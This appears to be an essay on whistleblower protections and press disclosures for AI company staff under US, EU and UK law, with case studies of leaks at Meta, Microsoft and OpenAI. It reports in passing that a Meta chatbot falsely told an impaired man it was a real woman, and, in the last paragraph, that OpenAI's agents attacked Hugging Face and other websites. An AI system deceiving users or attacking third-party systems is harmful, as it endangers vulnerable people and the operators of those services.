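The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom sometimes protects employees who tell a reporter about a danger. Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure when a danger is urgent or a problem goes unaddressed for a long time. They advise American legislators against such protection because it would be "unprecedented in the US". That is nearly true for private companies, but the law sometimes protects federal civil servants who talk to the press.

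### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The main European law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). A directive sets out what each member state's law must achieve, so an employee in Paris relies on French law and one in Dublin on Irish law. Member states may give more protection than the Directive requires.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. Besides employees, it protects contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, unpaid trainees, suppliers' staff, former employees, and job applicants who learned of a breach while applying. An outsider who tests a model without pay might qualify as a volunteer. The directive also bans retaliation against the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives, and against anyone who helps the whistleblower in confidence.

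Dana must reasonably believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. She can report a suspected breach, an attempt to conceal one, or a breach that is very likely to happen, so she wouldn't have to wait for the launch.

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel that keeps Dana's identity confidential. The company must acknowledge her report within seven days and, within another three months, tell her what it is doing about it. Member states should encourage people to report internally first, but Dana may go straight to an authority. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge her report, then three months to give her feedback, or six if it can justify the delay.

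If the company then punishes her, she only has to show a court that she made a report and suffered some harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the company proves it had good grounds. SB 53 requires the employee to show first that the report and the harm are probably linked. The Directive's examples of retaliation include blacklisting, psychiatric referrals and negative performance assessments. If Dana got a poor rating three months after her complaint, her company would have to justify it.

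No contract can take these rights away. Dana can disclose trade secrets if she reasonably believes she must do so to reveal the breach. She isn't liable for how she got the documents, unless getting them was a crime in itself. She could therefore copy a draft she had permission to open, but she couldn't hack into her manager's email to find it.

### When a leak to the press is protected

Under Article 15 of the Directive, Dana can normally go public only after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. She may try her employer first, but that alone isn't enough. If she reports the wrong doses to an authority on 1 March, two weeks before the launch, the authority may have until about 1 June to answer, or 1 September if it can justify the delay. Customers could be using the chatbot for most of that time.

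Dana may go public without waiting if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. Her transcripts support a good argument for this, because an overdose can kill. She may also go public at once if she reasonably believes that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence.

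All these exceptions require a breach of law. The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible in cases about free expression. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), Luxembourg had fined a PwC employee 1,000 euros for giving a journalist clients' tax documents. The court ruled in his favour, even though the tax arrangements were legal, after weighing the public interest in the documents against the harm the leak had caused. Dana could cite the ruling in any EU country or in Britain, but she would find it hard to predict the result before calling a reporter.

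### Article 87 of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. *Article 87* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the Directive to reports of infringements and to the people who make them.

Before August, the European Commission warned employees that they had no protection if they broke a confidentiality agreement to report a breach of the Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act as a product safety law. This was doubtful because the Directive's product safety category refers to a fixed list of laws. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) summarises the Commission's narrower view that some AI activities might fall under existing rules on product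 safety, consumer protection or privacy.

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before Article 87 took effect. The changes came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), does not change Article 87 or its starting date.

But the amendments did reduce what an employee can usefully report for now, because they postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency as the main new duty in August 2026. Duties for companies that make general-purpose models already applied, and the makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks.

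A general chatbot that gives wrong drug doses doesn't clearly break any of these rules. Dana might have a better case under consumer law if her company had advertised the chatbot as a safe source of medical advice.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act against model developers, launched a reporting tool for insiders in November 2025. The Commission's page, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, invites reports from people with a professional connection to companies that make general-purpose models or to AI systems the office supervises. Under the 2026 amendments, the office generally supervises a chatbot if one company made both the chatbot and its underlying model. If Dana's company had built its chatbot on another company's model, she would usually have to report to a national authority instead.

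According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool covers suspected breaches of the Act and harmful practices that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. It therefore covers some reports that the Directive does not protect. Dana could use it to report a dangerous practice that breaks no EU law, but if her company identified and dismissed her, she might have no claim under the Directive.

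She wouldn't have to give her name. She could upload documents in any EU language, then read updates and answer questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI says that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

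AIWI gave the office some advice on the tool's policies and says it can't verify how well the protections work in practice. The documents could still identify Dana, as they could if she leaked them to a reporter. She would also have to choose the right form, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* describes another one, for complaints from the public, that requires a name and contact details.

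The Commission's page doesn't give the number of reports received, so outsiders can't tell whether AI employees trust the tool. The office can act on a report by inspecting the EU premises of companies whose chatbots it supervises, questioning their staff and ordering the companies to keep documents. Such an order could preserve Dana's original draft, the best evidence that her manager changed it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

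On 29 August, the office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, some about security and outside evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* doesn't link the requests to any whistleblower's report.

### National differences and staff in America

Several countries were late in adopting the EU Whistleblower Directive, and in March 2025 the EU's top court ordered Germany to pay 34 million euros for the delay. National laws also differ in which reports they protect. Irish law protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee who reports a lawful but dangerous practice would therefore be much better protected in Ireland than in a country that adopted only the EU minimum.

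An employee normally sues a private company under national law, because the EU addressed the Directive to governments. If a country's whistleblower statute lists the EU laws it covers but not the AI Act, her employer could argue that she has no claim. She could answer that Article 87 of the Act applies directly in every member state. National courts have had little time to settle this.

Staff in the United States can also use the AI Office's tool, but for most of them its main protection is anonymity. AIWI says the Directive's ban on retaliation protects only people whose contracts come under EU law. California law may not protect a researcher in San Francisco who tells the office that her company has broken the AI Act, because Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers breaches of American law and SB 53 doesn't list a European authority among the permitted recipients. AIWI suggests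 that she may qualify for protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission if her information shows that the company misled shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure.

### The British law

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive. Its own law is the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The protection covers employees and many other workers, but generally not volunteers, job applicants or people who are genuinely self-employed.

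A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other kinds of wrongdoing. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, so the wrong doses in Dana's case qualify. Deliberately concealing evidence of such a danger also counts, so she could report her manager's edit too if she reasonably believed he was trying to hide the problem.

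The law protects her without further conditions if she tells her manager. If she tells a regulator, she must also reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true and that the law assigns the subject to that regulator. Britain has no single AI regulator, so she would have to choose from an official list that includes the Competition and Markets Authority for consumer matters and the Information Commissioner for personal data. She could also tell a member of the House of Commons about any matter on that list.

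The test for telling a journalist is stricter. Dana must reasonably believe the allegation is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must normally also have told her employer or a regulator first, unless she reasonably expected to be punished for it. She can skip that step too if no regulator covers the subject and she reasonably expected her employer to hide or destroy the evidence. An employment tribunal would consider how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing, whom she told and what her employer had done about her earlier complaint. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", she may go straight to the press, but the rules on truth, personal gain and reasonableness still apply.

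A British employee who goes public does not have to wait three months for an authority to act, as she often would under the EU Directive. But she cannot know beforehand whether a tribunal will find her decision to go public reasonable.

British law makes retaliation harder to prove. A dismissed employee's claim usually succeeds only if her disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, and if she hasn't worked long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, she generally has to prove that herself. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal accepted that a bank had dismissed an auditor for the way she criticised a colleague, rather than for the protected warning that included the criticism. If an employee wins, the law sets no upper limit on her compensation. A confidentiality agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

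Recent reform has been modest. In April 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of subjects for protected whistleblowing disclosures, but it did not change the test for disclosures to the media. Some members of Parliament have proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower in private members' bills, but such bills seldom become law without government support.

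### One reviewer under four sets of rules

Suppose Dana's manager deletes her recommendation to block the launch, as Jen Gennai reportedly did in Google's review of Bard. Dana objects to him by email, then reports the matter to an authority. Before it answers, she gives a reporter her draft and the transcripts. The company, which is publicly traded and trained the chatbot's model itself, dismisses her. The table shows whether the law would protect each disclosure in early December 2026.

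| Dana tells | US federal law | California law | EU law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Only if she reasonably suspects fraud or a breach of securities rules | Yes, if she reasonably believes the launch breaks a law; ordinary danger isn't enough | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law the Directive covers, and her email counts as an internal report | Yes, if she reasonably believes the doses endanger people and that reporting them is in the public interest |
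| An authority | Only for suspected fraud or breaches of securities rules | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a covered breach | Yes, if the authority covers the subject and she reasonably believes the allegation is substantially true |
| A reporter | No | No | Only if an exception in Article 15 applies, such as imminent danger from a covered breach | Probably, if she isn't paid and a tribunal finds her decision reasonable |
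| Main unsettled question | Whether hiding the doses misled investors | Whether the launch broke any law | Whether wrong doses breach a covered law | Whether she should have waited for the authority |

Dana's email to her manager may not be protected under EU law. The Directive defines internal reporting as any communication within the organisation about a breach, but it protects people who report "in accordance with" the article on official channels, so a court could decide that an ordinary email doesn't count. She could avoid this problem by sending the same text to the company's official channel.

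Talking to the reporter would be Dana's riskiest step in all four places. In London, she could argue that she had already told her employer, that the launch was days away and that people might take the wrong dose. In an EU country with only the minimum rules, she would need all of that, and the company would also have to be breaking the law. In San Francisco, she wouldn't be protected for talking to the reporter even if the company was clearly breaking the law, though she could still win a lawsuit if she proved that it had dismissed her for going to the authority.

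## What disclosures have changed

Dana could lose her job for talking to a reporter, so she would want to know whether it was likely to do any good. She could look for four kinds of effects. The company might change the product, by correcting the doses or postponing the launch. It might change its own rules, so that a manager can no longer delete a reviewer's recommendation. A regulator, court or legislature might act. The disclosure will also affect Dana herself, for better or worse.

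Any of these changes can also have another cause. The evidence that a disclosure led to a change is good if the company or authority says it acted because of the disclosure, or if a document shows what changed and when. Often, though, people infer an effect only because the change came soon after the disclosure.

### The main cases

| Disclosure | Product | Company's rules | Authorities | People |
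|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's review of Bard, 2023 | No known change | Standard launch requirements a year later (timing only) | No known action | Google broke up the reviewers' group in 2024 (timing only) |
| End of Microsoft's ethics team, 2023 | No known change | No known change, though Microsoft published staffing figures in reply | No known action | Members had already lost their jobs |
| Jones on Microsoft's image generator, 2024 | Microsoft blocked some prompts (documented) | No known change | No known action | He says Microsoft made him delete a public letter |
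| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Not relevant | OpenAI dropped the worst terms (documented) | Senators asked questions (documented); a bill followed a year later | OpenAI promised not to cancel former staff's vested equity |
| Right to Warn letter, 2024 | No known change | OpenAI published its reporting policy (timing only) | California required anonymous channels (timing only) | Six of the thirteen signers stayed anonymous |
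| GPT-4 test in India, 2024 and 2026 | No known change | No known change | No known action | The named critics had already left OpenAI |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | New limits on conversations with teenagers (documented) | Meta deleted several passages (documented) | Senate investigation (documented) | Source unknown |
| OpenAI's Astra model, 2026 | No known change | No known change | House Democrats questioned the dismissals (documented) | OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak inquiry; they deny being the source |

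OpenAI wrote to former staff to reverse the exit terms within days of Vox's story, so the story almost certainly prompted the change. The effect on Congress is less direct. Bullock and Arnold, two lawyers who follow the subject, write that the controversy helped convince employees, commentators and lawmakers that AI workers needed a new law, and that this led to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Their judgement is reasonable, but the bill hasn't passed.

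Two days after publishing its story about Shane Jones, CNBC reported that Microsoft had started blocking several of the prompts in the story. The prompt "car accident", one of the harmless requests that worried Jones most, still produced disturbing pictures.

Meta is the only company in the table known to have withdrawn a product, even partly, because of a disclosure. Most of the stories came out after the launch, too late to stop the release.

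### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published two articles about how Meta wanted its chatbots to behave. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize in 2026, and both articles are reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Horwitz had seen an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors who built and trained the chatbots used it to decide which answers to treat as acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

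Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let it help a user argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. It could tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because Meta did not require its information to be accurate. The document did forbid definitive medical advice in phrases such as "I recommend". A reviewer at Meta who found Dana's wrong doses might have learned that they did not violate the policy.

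Horwitz's second article was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had been impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, assured him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York and died three days later, in March 2025. The document did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be people or proposing meetings.

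Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta hadn't revised the rules until Reuters made them public. This is slightly wrong, because Meta removed the passages before Reuters published the story.

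Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the document's approval by three departments, though perhaps few of the approvers read all 200 pages. Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults, and refused to give Reuters the revised document.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. A written rule with examples is harder for a company to dismiss as a malfunction than a bad conversation is. Willison (2025) understood why Meta kept its rules document confidential, but thought such documents were among the best descriptions of how these systems could be expected to behave.

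Within a day, Senator Josh Hawley's office announced in *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025) that the Senate subcommittee he chaired would investigate whether Meta's chatbots harmed children and whether the company had misled the public. *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (Chalfant, 2025) reported a further letter from senators of both parties the following week. Forty-four state attorneys general also called for stronger protection of children, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*. By the end of August, Meta had announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content with teenagers.

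Hawley later widened his inquiry to other technology companies. Zuckerberg declined to testify, and Meta handed over some of the records. The leak got officials' attention, but an investigation does not itself create a new rule. Markey had asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots in September 2023, nearly two years before the leak, and the company had ignored him. When he asked again in September 2025, he quoted Meta's own document.

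In January 2026 Meta went further and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready, though they could still use its general assistant. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* connects the suspension with the earlier reports. But Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) points out that it coincided with the start of a trial in New Mexico over whether Meta had failed to protect children on its platforms. Meta lost in March and had to pay $375 million. The leak may have contributed to the suspension, but the trial explains the timing at least as well.

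Not everything Meta has since done for teenagers can be credited to the leak. In August 2026 the company settled with 52 attorneys general. The protections listed in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), such as a default two-hour daily limit, apply to Facebook and Instagram and address long-standing complaints about social media.

Reuters didn't say who had shown it the document, so nobody outside can tell what the disclosure cost that person.

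### What research on whistleblowing has measured

The systematic evidence comes mostly from other industries. Beri and Baker chose their 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that defends whistleblowers. They recorded 58 fields for each case, mainly from interviews and news reports. Every report in the sample succeeded, so the study can't show how likely Dana's is to succeed.

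The cases give some idea of how much a successful disclosure changes. At least 67 percent involved an organisation that had faced an earlier whistleblower, and at least 53 percent involved one that later faced another. A disclosure can apparently end one practice without reforming the organisation. However, the median organisation had about 38,000 employees, and one that large has many chances to produce a second whistleblower.

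Although retaliation was common, the personal results varied. Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent and made little difference to those of another 23 to 40 percent, but four of the thirty whistleblowers received death threats. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, the media 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where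 they could often earn a share of the money the government recovered, and 14 percent in other industries.

Seventeen percent is much less than the 40 percent of fraud that whistleblowers supposedly uncover, a figure repeated in Ganz and Koch's guide to AI whistleblowing law. The larger number appears to come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which regularly surveys fraud investigators about their cases. Of the 2,410 cases in its 2016 report, tips exposed 39.1 percent and internal audits exposed 16.5 percent, the same audit figure that Ganz and Koch give. Only about half of the tips came from people known to be employees, and many of the others came from customers, suppliers and anonymous callers. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly 20 percent of the cases, plus any exposed by staff who reported anonymously.

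The survey also concerns people who cheat their own employer, for example by stealing cash or inflating expenses. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know, whereas Dana's managers would have to delay a product if they listened to her. The percentages are all shares of detected fraud, so they can't show how much stayed hidden.

Cause is also hard to establish in research on internal reporting. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed nearly two million internal reports in a study that AIWI cites in its campaign. They found that companies that used their reporting systems much more than average (by one standard deviation) had about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20 percent less in settlements over three years. Hearing about problems early may have helped these companies, or well-run companies may both attract more reports and get sued less.

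The findings about retaliation probably apply best to AI, because managers have much the same reasons to punish an unwelcome report about a model as one about an invoice. Those about detection apply less well. Investigators can trace missing money, and a court can eventually decide whether someone committed fraud. But if a researcher says a model is too dangerous to release and the company releases it without a disaster, she may have been wrong, or the company may have been lucky. Only 20 percent of Beri and Baker's cases were about safety violations. Nobody can therefore calculate from these studies what share of AI dangers employees would reveal, or how often their warnings would be right.

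### Whether pressure from staff and the press works

Wiblin thinks the record of holding AI companies to account is remarkable, given how few people have tried. He argues that many employees sincerely want their company to behave well, and that executives are afraid these employees will decide they work for the bad guys. A company with that reputation would find it harder to keep and hire researchers, so an embarrassing story can hurt it even if no customer leaves and no law applies.

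AI companies compete hard for researchers. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. OpenAI's reversal on exit terms also fits Wiblin's argument, because those terms threatened its employees' money.

Wiblin's latest example is the draft federal bill that Anthropic agreed to revise after it leaked and drew criticism. Under the leaked text, the government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary convinced a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. He was only partly satisfied with the promised changes, because at first the company seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to halt a model themselves.

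Pressure seems to have worked there. But this is weak evidence that Anthropic feared losing staff, because much of the pressure came from safety advocates outside the company, and Anthropic also had to win over legislators.

Other cases count against the theory. OpenAI kept closing and reorganising safety teams even after losing many of its safety staff in 2024. Executives may worry less about losing safety researchers than about losing the people who make models more capable. Employees showed their power most strongly in 2023, when their threat of mass resignation helped return Altman to OpenAI and defeat the directors who had tried to hold him to account.

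Press reports can sometimes change a company's practices without an insider's help. Katyal describes how a 2016 report exposed that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook at first defended the practice, then removed the option for housing, credit and job advertisements three months later. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint about another Facebook tool, which it said let employers show job advertisements only to men. Reporters could test Facebook's advertising system and Meta's chatbots from outside, but testing couldn't have shown them that Meta had approved the chatbots' behaviour in writing. Katyal sees trade secrecy as a main reason outsiders can't hold companies to account for their algorithms, and protecting whistleblowers as one way to counter it.

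### The case against leaking

There is a serious case against employees leaking, even when the company is in the wrong. A safety team needs to be able to argue openly and guess wrong. If its members think a colleague may forward their messages to a reporter, they will say less, and managers will share test results with fewer people, so fewer people will be able to notice a danger. A leak can also hurt innocent colleagues, as may have happened in OpenAI's inquiry into the Astra leak.

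The evidence on whether leaks help or harm the teams they come from is anecdotal. The usual reply to the claim that leaks damage trust is that trust has often broken down before anyone calls a reporter. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act on their report. That's a good reason for companies to improve their internal channels, but it doesn't show that a leak leaves the team better off.

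Reviewers may also write less down. If Dana knows that "not ready" could end up in a headline, she might say it only in person, and nobody could later prove that she did. There is some evidence of this at Meta. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress internal documents. The employees alleged that after Frances Haugen's leak in 2021, Meta's lawyers began to screen and sometimes veto research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022.

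A company worried that its records could be used against it has reason to keep fewer of them even if nobody leaks, because they can also come out in court. In the New Mexico trial, the court examined hundreds of Meta's internal documents and emails. When Markey asked Meta in 2023 whether it had studied how chatbots affect young people, he got no answer, and he concluded that Meta either was hiding such research or had never done any. Laws that require written risk assessments could reduce the problem, since keeping no record would then be illegal.

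A leak can reveal information that helps a criminal or a competitor. The clearest example from 2023 is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company couldn't get back. That leak wasn't a warning, and an employee can usually describe a danger without handing over a model. Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules without giving anyone the means to build a weapon. With Astra, it was harder to describe the danger without helping competitors, because they might want to copy the same technique that worried safety researchers. An employee in that position has a much stronger reason to go to a regulator or a member of Congress, who can examine the details in private.

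Finally, a leaked document may be incomplete. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach". He said the estimate was rough and too high because it included many legitimate advertisements. He may be right, since a leaked file can contain an early estimate that was later corrected, but he declined to give the corrected figure when Reuters asked for it.

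Companies' own accounts can be incomplete too. Koch, Turner and Scorah point out that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the public learned of further incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. OpenAI had kept at least one of these quiet for weeks. Altman admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" to disclose them.
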